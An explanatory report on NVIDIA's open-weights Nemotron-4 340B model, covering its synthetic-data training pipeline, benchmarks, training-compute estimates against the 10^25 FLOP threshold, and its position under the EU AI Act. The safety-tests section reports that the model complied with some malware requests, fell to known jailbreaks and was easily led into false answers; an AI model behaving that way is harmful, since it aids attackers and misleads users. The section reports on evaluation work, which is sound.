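# Nemotron-4 340B: an open-weights model trained above 10^25 FLOP

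## The model NVIDIA released in June 2024

Nemotron-4 340B is a large language model that the American chipmaker NVIDIA released on 14 June 2024. NVIDIA meant it mainly to help developers train their own models by generating synthetic data, which consists of training examples written by a model instead of collected from people. Anyone may download it. It differs from the many other downloadable models released that year in how much computation was used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the training took about 1.8×10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25. A model above the EU's threshold has therefore been available to the public since 2024, which makes Nemotron-4 340B a useful case for examining what the threshold identifies.

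A language model is a long list of numbers and a procedure for using them to predict the next piece of a text. The numbers are called parameters, or weights. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them gradually to improve the predictions. Nemotron-4 340B is named for its parameter count, which is about 341 billion. The pieces of text are called tokens, and a token is usually a common word or part of a longer or rarer one. Developers also measure training text in tokens, and this model was trained on 9 trillion.

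Our World in Data defines one floating-point operation, or FLOP, as a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model's developer takes on extra legal duties. Thresholds are attractive partly because a developer can work out whether a model exceeds one before anyone has tested what the model can do.

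A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for download, even if it releases nothing else. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) lists NVIDIA's other releases as code for training and running the model, the prompts it used to generate data, and a set of human ratings. The list does not include the 9 trillion tokens of training text. Still, someone who has the weights can run the model on private machines and retrain it for other purposes, whatever the developer later decides.

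### Three models and a licence

NVIDIA released three models. Nemotron-4-340B-Base continues whatever text a user supplies. Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct is the Base model after further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation in English. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward grades answers. To build it, NVIDIA replaced the Base model's final layer, which is used to choose the next token, with one that scores an answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum of these scores gives an overall grade. Many reward models learn only which of two answers people prefer, and NVIDIA found that separate scores were better at distinguishing a helpful answer from one that is merely long. In its announcement, NVIDIA presented Instruct and Reward as parts of one pipeline, in which Instruct generates data and Reward filters it.

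The *NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement* (NVIDIA, 2024) lets users build commercial products on the models, modify them and distribute the modified versions, without payment or time limit. NVIDIA also disclaims ownership of the models' outputs, which is important for a model designed to generate training data. The agreement defines a modified copy of the model as a "derivative model" but excludes outputs from that definition, so the conditions for distributing the model do not apply to its outputs, for which the user is responsible.

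Those conditions are light. A person who redistributes the model must include the agreement and a one-line notice. The uses that NVIDIA names as prohibited, such as illegal surveillance and illegal harassment, are already against the law. Anyone who brings a copyright or patent suit alleging that the model infringes loses the licence to it. NVIDIA may also change the agreement at any time to comply with legal requirements, and users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. That gives the company a contractual claim over copies already downloaded, but no technical means of recalling them. NVIDIA has since deprecated the hosted *nemotron-4-340b-reward* service on its website and told users to move to another model, which does not affect existing downloads. NVIDIA (2026) kept the permissive approach in the *NVIDIA Open Model Agreement* of April 2026, which still allows commercial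 use and derivatives and retains the waiver on outputs.

Running the model takes hardware that a company or university laboratory can find but a hobbyist mostly cannot. NVIDIA chose the model's size so that it would fit on one DGX H100, a server with eight of the company's H100 chips. In FP8, a number format that takes one byte, the model's 341 billion parameters occupy 341 gigabytes, and the eight chips have 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total. In BF16, a more precise format that takes two bytes, the parameters alone need 682 gigabytes, too much for one server. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Base* therefore specifies sixteen H100s, which means two servers, or eight of the newer H200s. The card also gives the download size as 635.23 GB. Read as binary gigabytes, that is almost exactly two bytes for each of 341 billion parameters, which provides a small independent check on the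 parameter count.

### What went into the Base model

NVIDIA trained the models between December 2023 and May 2024, on text with a cutoff of June 2023. The design is a decoder-only transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with 96 layers. It is dense, meaning that it uses essentially all of its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it needs less arithmetic for the same total size. The model can take in 4,096 tokens at a time, roughly 3,000 words of English, so it cannot process a long document all at once.

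The training text was 70% English, 15% other languages and 15% computer code. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* counts 53 natural languages and 43 programming languages, and says the English part included web documents, news articles, scientific papers and books.

NVIDIA trained the model on this text in two phases, first on 8 trillion tokens and then on another trillion with a different mix of data. Most of the last trillion came from sources the model had already seen, with greater weight on the better ones. In the smaller remainder, NVIDIA introduced some question-and-answer examples and gave more weight to subjects where the model's accuracy was low. NVIDIA also lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, more steeply in this phase. It found that these changes together improved the model significantly.

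### How models wrote the alignment data

A model fresh from pretraining predicts text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into a good assistant through alignment training, which usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Paid annotators traditionally produce both kinds of example, but NVIDIA considered this slow and expensive. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes how the company used models to generate nearly all of the examples instead.

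The process starts with prompts, the questions and requests a user might type. NVIDIA had Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, list broad topics and then subtopics under each. Together with topics that staff collected by hand, these came to 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions about them, then rewrote the questions in more detail because its first attempts tended to be very short. For mathematics and programming, it worked from 17,000 mathematical keywords and 12,000 Python keywords. NVIDIA also gave some prompts requirements that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and mixed in real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The real requests seem to have been harder, since the reward model rated Mixtral's answers to them as less helpful on average than its answers to the synthetic prompts.

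NVIDIA used the prompts to generate three-turn dialogues, with a model writing both the assistant's replies and the user's follow-up messages. NVIDIA found that it had to specify a personality for the simulated user, and it removed polite phrases so that the messages looked more like what people type. The reward model then scored each dialogue, and NVIDIA discarded those below a set threshold.

Preference fine-tuning needs prompts with two answers, one better than the other. Several intermediate versions of the model supplied the answers. When a problem had a known solution, or a program could check the result, NVIDIA marked a correct answer as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. For most prompts, which allow no such check, it first had a language model compare the two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time, and kept the pair only if the verdict was the same both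 times. It later switched to the reward model, which was more accurate on the hardest-to-distinguish pairs in RewardBench, a public test of how well models recognise the better of two answers. In that category the reward model was right 87% of the time and the language-model judge 54%, when guessing would give 50%. A stronger judge would have narrowed this gap but not closed it, since NVIDIA's own results table lists GPT-4-0125-preview at 74.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 80.6% in the same category.

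NVIDIA then repeated the cycle with a better generator while pretraining was still going on. It had used data from Mixtral to align an early checkpoint of Nemotron (a saved copy of the unfinished model), and the result outperformed Mixtral. That model replaced Mixtral as the generator, and NVIDIA used its higher-quality data to align a later checkpoint. NVIDIA concluded that the teacher model doesn't limit how good the student can become. The early checkpoint already outperformed Mixtral's base model before training on any of the dialogues, so the data only had to bring out abilities the checkpoint had gained in pretraining.

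NVIDIA used little fine-tuning data compared with the 9 trillion tokens used in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning used about 800,000 coding examples and then 200,000 of mixed kinds. For the preference stage, NVIDIA used 160,000 examples with an established method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and 300,000 with a new one, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). DPO considers only which of two answers is better, and it pushes the model to favour that answer more strongly even when the other is nearly as good. RPO also considers how much better the answer is. It adjusts the model until its preference for one answer over the other, measured by how much more likely it has become to write that answer, matches the gap between the reward model's scores. Three rounds of RPO raised the share of prompts on which the model followed every checkable instruction from 61.7% to 79.9%.

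People contributed about 20,000 examples. Half went into supervised fine-tuning. The other half, which NVIDIA published as HelpSteer2, went into the reward model and preference fine-tuning. Models generated over 98% of the alignment data. That figure excludes the pretraining text, which contained almost all of the tokens. It also understates the role people played, because NVIDIA trained the reward model on the human ratings in HelpSteer2 and then used it to select which synthetic dialogues to keep.

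### Results as of 2024

The Reward model was the family's clearest success. It scored 92.0 on RewardBench, the highest result at the time of release, ahead of a model from the Canadian company Cohere at 89.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 84.7. By 1 October 2024, two smaller models had passed it. The leaderboard in the model card for NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* listed that model, which has about a fifth of the parameters, at 94.1 and a 27-billion-parameter model from another developer at 93.8. The older NVIDIA model still scored slightly higher than its successor on the benchmark's hard pairs, 87.1 against 85.7.

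The Base model did well against smaller open models on most of NVIDIA's tests, but Instruct, the aligned version, had mixed results. Compared with GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from November 2023, Instruct was better at following checkable instructions (79.9% against 77.1%) and worse on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (8.22 against 8.79). On HumanEval, which asks for short programs, Instruct solved 73.2% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 85.4%. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2, open models with about 70 billion parameters, also did better than Instruct on HumanEval, solving 81.7% and 86.0%.

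NVIDIA also asked trained annotators to rate answers from Instruct and GPT-4-1106-preview to 136 prompts in ten categories, from brainstorming to summarising. When NVIDIA converted the ratings into head-to-head outcomes, Instruct won 28.2% of the comparisons, tied 46.6% and lost 25.2%. These percentages fit 408 comparisons, three per prompt, which would mean 115 wins and 103 losses. If each model were equally likely to win an untied comparison, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40% of the time, so the result supports only rough parity with GPT-4. The evaluation also relied on NVIDIA's own annotators and choice of prompts.

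### Safety tests

NVIDIA tested the aligned model, Instruct, for safety in three ways. To test content safety, it gave the model risky prompts from its own AEGIS dataset and used a classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe. Instruct gave few unsafe answers, about as few as Llama 3 70B, but some were on planning crimes and on regulated drugs. NVIDIA noted that the classifier mislabels some safe answers as well as some unsafe ones. NVIDIA also used Garak, an automated scanner, to probe for security weaknesses such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) and the leaking of training data. Finally, it used red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad answers, but the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* includes no separate results from it.

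NVIDIA wrote in the announcement that the model had "performed well across a wide range of risk indicators", but the technical report describes several weaknesses. The model refused some requests for help with malware and complied with others, including blunt ones such as a request to write a virus. It was easy to lead into false answers, such as that some prime numbers are not prime. It was also susceptible to known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. NVIDIA gives a "pass rate below 30%" for these without defining a pass, so the model may have resisted fewer than 30% of the attempts, or fewer than 30% may have succeeded. The first reading fits better with the surrounding text, which presents jailbreaks as a weakness. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct* lists "None" under measures taken to mitigate bias.

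These tests measured whether the model would produce objectionable text, not how much the text would help someone who meant harm. NVIDIA did not check whether the malware code worked. The report mentions biological agents only as an example within a content category, alongside guns and explosives, and describes no test of whether the model could help someone make such an agent. This gap matters more than usual because the model's weights are open. A user who finds that Instruct refuses a request can retrain it, or start from the Base model, which never went through the full alignment process.

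### What NVIDIA has used it for

NVIDIA advertised the model as a tool for training other models, and the documented cases of this use are NVIDIA's own. The most direct case is in *Nemotron-H* (2025), which describes a family of models with 8 to 56 billion parameters. NVIDIA used Nemotron-4 340B to turn OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into dialogues in which a knowledgeable speaker guides a less experienced one. This expanded the collection from 14 billion tokens to over 100 billion. In controlled experiments, the expanded collection raised scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, by 18 points. Nemotron-4 340B was also one of several models that wrote another 230 billion tokens of instruction-style examples for the same family.

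*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used the model as a grader to help sort a huge web crawl by quality. Running a 341-billion-parameter model over every page would have been far too expensive, so Su and colleagues had Instruct score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and trained a small classifier to reproduce the scores. They then used that classifier and two others to sort the whole crawl. The resulting dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that took about half of its training text from the dataset scored 70.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It is hard to say how much of that gain traces back to Nemotron-4 340B, because the dataset also includes 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens generated with the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo.

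The dialogues may not have needed so large a model either. In *Nemotron-MIND*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues released 138 billion tokens of mathematical conversations generated by Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, but they developed the method with Llama 3 70B. Training on the Llama 3 70B conversations raised GSM8K scores by up to 13.42 points. When they generated the conversations with Llama 3 8B instead, training on them still produced a better model than training on the raw pages. They attribute the improvement more to the conversations' step-by-step structure than to the size of the model that generated them.

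## How its training compute is estimated

Epoch AI's figure of 1.8×10^25 FLOP comes from two numbers that NVIDIA published: the model's 340 billion parameters and its 9 trillion training tokens. The rule that connects them is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this rule, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still describes the reasoning behind it as the usual convention.

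### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters belong to large grids of numbers. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter in a grid by an input and adds the result to a running total. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, therefore takes 2 operations per parameter for each token.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For each grid, the computer calculates how the error depends on the grid's parameters and how it depends on the grid's inputs. It needs the second result to continue into the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains. The backward pass therefore takes 4 operations per parameter, and the forward pass's 2 bring the total to 6. *Language Models are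 Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same reasoning. Adjusting the parameters takes little arithmetic by comparison, because it happens once per batch, and most of Nemotron's batches held 9.4 million tokens.

For Nemotron-4 340B, 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion comes to 1.84×10^25, which Epoch rounds to 1.8×10^25.

The estimate depends slightly on which parameters one counts. About 9.4 billion of Nemotron's are embedding parameters, which translate between tokens and the lists of numbers that the model works with. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* left such parameters out, while the later "Chinchilla" study included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. Without them, Nemotron has 331.6 billion parameters and the total is 1.79×10^25 FLOP. A more exact count would leave out only the half used for input, because the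 model looks up each input token in a table, which takes no multiplication. It uses the other half to calculate a score for each of 256,000 possible output tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this convention, which gives 1.82×10^25 FLOP for Nemotron. These two results and the one that includes all the parameters are within 3% of one another.

The rule also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which compares each token with the others in the text. The compute needed for these comparisons depends on the length of the text and not on the number of parameters. If every token is compared with all 4,096 positions in Nemotron's window, the comparisons take 12 × 96 layers × 18,432 (the width of each layer) × 4,096, or about 8.7×10^10 FLOP per token. The parameters account for about 2×10^12 FLOP per token, so attention adds about 4%. That is an upper limit, because a token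 in this kind of model can draw only on the tokens before it. *CWM* halves its estimate of attention compute for this reason, which would reduce the addition for Nemotron to about 2%.

### Checking the figure against the hardware

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. This share, the model FLOP utilisation (MFU), counts only the arithmetic that training the model requires. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* gives the number of chips, the time per training step and the MFU for three stages, over which NVIDIA increased the batch size and added chips. The duration of each stage is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps.

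The largest stage covered 7.6 trillion tokens. Each step processed 2,304 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 9.4 million tokens, so the stage took about 805,000 steps. At 8 seconds per step, it lasted 6.44 million seconds, or about 75 days. NVIDIA used 6,144 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and achieved 41% of that peak. The chips together performed about 2.5×10^18 useful FLOP per second, or 1.6×10^25 FLOP over the 75 days.

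| Stage | H100 chips | Seconds per step | MFU | Tokens | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 1,536 | 10.3 | 42.4% | 0.2 trillion | 8 | 0.04×10^25 |
| Medium batches | 3,072 | 10.3 | 42.3% | 0.2 trillion | 4 | 0.04×10^25 |
| Full batches | 6,144 | 8.0 | 41.0% | 7.6 trillion | 75 | 1.61×10^25 |
| Final trillion, assuming the same rate | 6,144 | 8.0 | 41.0% | 1 trillion | 10 | 0.21×10^25 |
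| Total | | | | 9 trillion | 96 | 1.90×10^25 |

The first 8 trillion tokens account for about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, and the last trillion brings the total to about 1.9×10^25. The 96 days also fit within the training period of December 2023 to May 2024.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) explains that developers calculate MFU by dividing the number of tokens the system processes per second by the number it could process at peak speed, which they work out from a formula for the FLOP per token. They don't count the operations inside the chips, so multiplying by the MFU mostly recovers the developer's own formula.

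The choice of formula can change the estimate, as NVIDIA's later publications show. The company distributes benchmarking recipes, which are scripts that customers can use to time the training of this design on their own chips. An older recipe gives 1.01×10^16 FLOP for training on one 4,096-token sequence. NVIDIA's *NeMo Nemotron4 Pretrain 25.04.01 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) gives 8.62×10^15, about 15% less.

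The two figures differ because the older formula treats Nemotron's key and value matrices as full-sized. Attention uses four parameter matrices in each layer, for queries, keys, values and outputs. In Nemotron, 96 sets of queries share 8 sets of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are a twelfth of the usual size. Treating them as full-sized adds 1.47×10^15 FLOP per sequence, which accounts for the entire difference. NVIDIA's *NeMo Nemotron4 Pretrain 25.04 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), published about two weeks before the corrected version, still used the older formula. The two recipes list identical times per step, but the correction lowered the MFU on 256 chips from 58.6% to 50.0%.

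The larger count is wrong for this model and would put the whole training run at 2.2×10^25 FLOP. The chips, step times and MFU in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* imply about 8.6×10^15 FLOP per sequence, so NVIDIA evidently used the correct size there. The corrected formula still counts attention across the full window without halving it, which explains most of the difference between 1.8×10^25 and 1.9×10^25 FLOP.

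The hardware estimate can be made without NVIDIA's MFU. At their theoretical peak, the chips would have performed about 4.6×10^25 FLOP in the 96 days. Epoch AI's methods documentation, *Estimation*, gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs, which implies a total between 1.4×10^25 and 2.3×10^25. The total would fall below 10^25 only if utilisation had been under 22%. Some developers report rates that low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21%, though for newer chips and a mixture-of-experts model. For Nemotron's own design, NVIDIA's benchmark on 2,048 H100s processed 231 tokens per second per chip. The full-size run processed 192, which is plausible for three times as many chips.

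The hardware may have done somewhat more arithmetic than any of these totals include. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. MFU excludes this repeated work. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a selective version of the technique and gives a formula for the extra computation, which is about 4% for a model of Nemotron's dimensions.

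### How far above the line

At this size, the model passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.9 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training. The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error. If the estimate of 1.8×10^25 FLOP were too high by that much, the total would still be about 1.3×10^25 FLOP.

The model's training compute would be below 10^25 FLOP only if NVIDIA's parameter count or token count were badly wrong. With 9 trillion tokens, the model would need fewer than 185 billion parameters. Anyone who downloads the weights can rule that out, and the published layer dimensions also give the 331.6 billion non-embedding parameters. The token count is harder to check because it isn't recorded in the weights. The hardware estimate isn't an independent check either, because the number of steps, and therefore the training duration, is derived from the token count. The compute estimate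 therefore relies on NVIDIA's reported token count, but NVIDIA would have had to overstate it by more than 80% for the true compute to be below 10^25 FLOP.

Fine-tuning adds almost nothing to the total. NVIDIA trained once on the 800,000 coding examples and three times on the 200,000 mixed ones. Adding one pass through the 160,000 DPO pairs and three rounds of RPO, each with one pass through 300,000 pairs, gives about 3.5 million sequences. Even if every sequence filled the 4,096-token window, they would contain 14 billion tokens and require about 3×10^22 FLOP. Preference fine-tuning also runs a frozen copy of the model for comparison, which raises the total to about 3.5×10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining. NVIDIA tried several settings for some stages, but even ten complete repetitions would add only about 2%. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the synthetic examples, which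 has no published total.

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. When developers publish too little to use either method, it infers compute from benchmark scores. In 2025, Epoch used all three methods to compile a list of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and labelled each estimate "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative". The estimate for Nemotron-4 340B is high-precision because NVIDIA published the model's size and the amount of training data.

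Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is higher, at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, but imprecise. OpenAI did not disclose the figures needed to calculate it directly, so Epoch relied on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of training. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table from Epoch's database, gives a 90% confidence interval of 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Because part of that interval is below 10^25 FLOP, it is less certain that GPT-4 exceeded the threshold than that Nemotron did, even though Nemotron's estimate is lower.

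The benchmark method is even less reliable. For each test, Epoch fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its score. It takes the median estimate across tests. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used about 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its benchmark scores was 1.5×10^25. Epoch used the same method to estimate 1.6×10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

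Epoch's labels are only a rough guide to the precision of its estimates. Its database grades the Nemotron estimate "Confident", which Epoch defines as a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, a range of 0.6×10^25 to 5.4×10^25 FLOP. The evidence for this model supports a much narrower range. For other models, the evidence is weaker than the label suggests. The list gives GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, a high-precision estimate of 1.2×10^25 FLOP, but according to its notes in the table, Epoch found no published parameter count and used someone else's speculative figure of 200 billion.

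### Whether it was the first open-weights model above 10^25

Before June 2024, developers had released many large models for download, but had trained them with much less compute than Nemotron-4 340B. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* found that almost half of the models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP had downloadable weights, and that most of those had used less than 10^24 FLOP.

Going by Epoch's list, Nemotron-4 340B was the first open-weights language model trained above 10^25 FLOP. Eleven language models above that threshold are listed with earlier release dates, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, but none had open weights. Their developers offered them only through online services or, in one case, did not release the model at all. The next open-weights models on the list are Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released 39 days after Nemotron on 23 July 2024, and Mistral Large 2, released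 a day later.

The closest earlier candidate is Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024. Epoch estimates its training compute at 7.9×10^24 FLOP, the average of two estimates. Counting operations gives 6.3×10^24. Meta's reported 6.4 million chip-hours give 9.8×10^24 if utilisation was 43%, and would give 10^25 at 44%. The operation count is the better estimate here because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. By that count, Meta would have needed almost 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and it reported a little over 15 trillion.

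An earlier open-weights model above 10^25 FLOP may also have gone unnoticed. Epoch searched leading developers' releases, benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It listed another 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out. Epoch AI's *Records* shows a compute figure for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its wider database. Still, a downloadable model is harder to overlook than a private one because anyone can see its size, and few organisations had a cluster that could train one past 10^25 FLOP before June 2024. Nemotron-4 340B is therefore best described as the first known open-weights model above 10^25 FLOP.

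## How the EU AI Act applies to the model

The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024, one day before NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B. It entered into force that August, and its rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but NVIDIA does not yet have to meet the resulting duties.

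Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them takes a risk.

### Why the presumption covers it

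The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission uses a working test: the model must have taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Nemotron-4 340B generates text and took about 180 times that much compute to train.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. These rules apply even though NVIDIA is American and charges nothing for the model. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model, so the Base, Instruct and Reward versions count as one.

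Under the current text of Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

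The European Commission's definition of "cumulative" training compute includes pretraining, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data that the developer keeps private. Fine-tuning and synthetic data add little to the total for Nemotron-4 340B. Its fine-tuning data came to at most 14 billion tokens. Even if NVIDIA had generated a hundred times that amount with the full-size model and discarded most of it, the generation would have added only about 5% to the estimate of 1.8×10^25 FLOP. Providers need not count calculations repeated to save memory, tests of the finished model, or the training of reward models.

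A provider may estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's design, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. It cannot deduct this margin from its estimate, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.1×10^25 FLOP still has to notify the Commission.

### What NVIDIA would have to do

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total training compute before pretraining starts, because they reserve their chips well in advance. A notification can therefore be due long before the model is finished. In it, the provider must state the compute to two significant figures and explain the calculation.

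NVIDIA finished training Nemotron-4 340B in May 2024, before the Act was in force, so it did not have to notify at the time. Article 111(3) gives providers of older models until 2 August 2027 to take the steps needed to comply with "the obligations laid down in this Regulation". Notification is one of those obligations, so the natural reading is that NVIDIA has until then to notify. The guidelines do not discuss notification for older models separately.

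Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as follows:

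- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track, document and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties suit a model that runs on its developer's servers better than one that anybody can download. Cybersecurity is meant partly to prevent theft, which matters little once the weights are public. NVIDIA also cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines, so it would learn of most incidents only from others. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but NVIDIA could only end its own distribution.

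The Act would require the most new work on evaluation. NVIDIA's 2024 safety tests mainly measured whether the model produced objectionable text, and would probably fall short of the state of the art in 2027. NVIDIA would also have to summarise a 9-trillion-token training set that it has never published. The European Commission makes some allowance for older models on this requirement. Their providers need not retrain them or make them unlearn material where that is impossible, where information about the data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any such case.

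### The open-source exemptions

Open weights reduce the duties of providers below the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts them from the two documentation duties if the licence is free and open-source and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. Another provision exempts them from appointing an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, so NVIDIA cannot rely on them while Nemotron-4 340B is presumed to be one.

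If NVIDIA rebutted the presumption of systemic risk, its licence would help determine whether the model qualified for the Act's open-source exemptions. In its guidelines, the European Commission requires that anyone be allowed to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It rejects licences that are limited to research or that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, but it accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. NVIDIA's permissive licence would probably qualify. The main doubt is about a clause that lets NVIDIA change the terms later to comply with legal requirements, because the guidelines do not address such clauses.

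### The argument from age

A provider can submit arguments with its notification that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks despite meeting the threshold. The most obvious argument for Nemotron-4 340B is that it is old. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says that this level changes over time. It compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A model could therefore have been among the most advanced when it was released but not three years later.

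NVIDIA would have good evidence for this. In its own 2024 tests, Instruct only roughly matched a 2023 version of GPT-4 and trailed smaller open models at programming. Today's leading models are much stronger. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders which argues that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, have acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities. NVIDIA's 2024 model seems unlikely to rank among them.

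The provider bears the burden of proof, however, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers benchmark results, other evidence of capability, and how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Nemotron-4 340B exceeds it by about 80%. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. The duties for systemic-risk models continue to apply after the provider submits its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. It can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model on other grounds later.

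The late deadline helps NVIDIA because it can notify in 2027, when the argument from age will be strongest. Article 52 lets providers submit these arguments with their notification, and allows later requests for reassessment only for models that the Commission itself designated. There is no express procedure for a provider that notified promptly without arguments and wants to claim two years later that its model has fallen behind.

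### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

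Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name the recipients in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models, and said that others had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Uuk records that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. The open letter he summarises urged EU leaders to take enforcement beyond information requests, and argued that the EU should build the capacity to check what providers declare about their compute.

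NVIDIA does not appear to have commented publicly on how the Act applies to Nemotron-4 340B, and no notification for the model is publicly known. This is weak evidence of what the company has told the Commission. Notifications go through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and NVIDIA's is probably not due yet. The company's European marketing has also shifted to newer models. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, promotes models such as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which reached the market too late for the 2027 deadline to apply.

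Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Such a list would partly settle how the Act applies to Nemotron-4 340B, but none seems to have been public by early December 2026.

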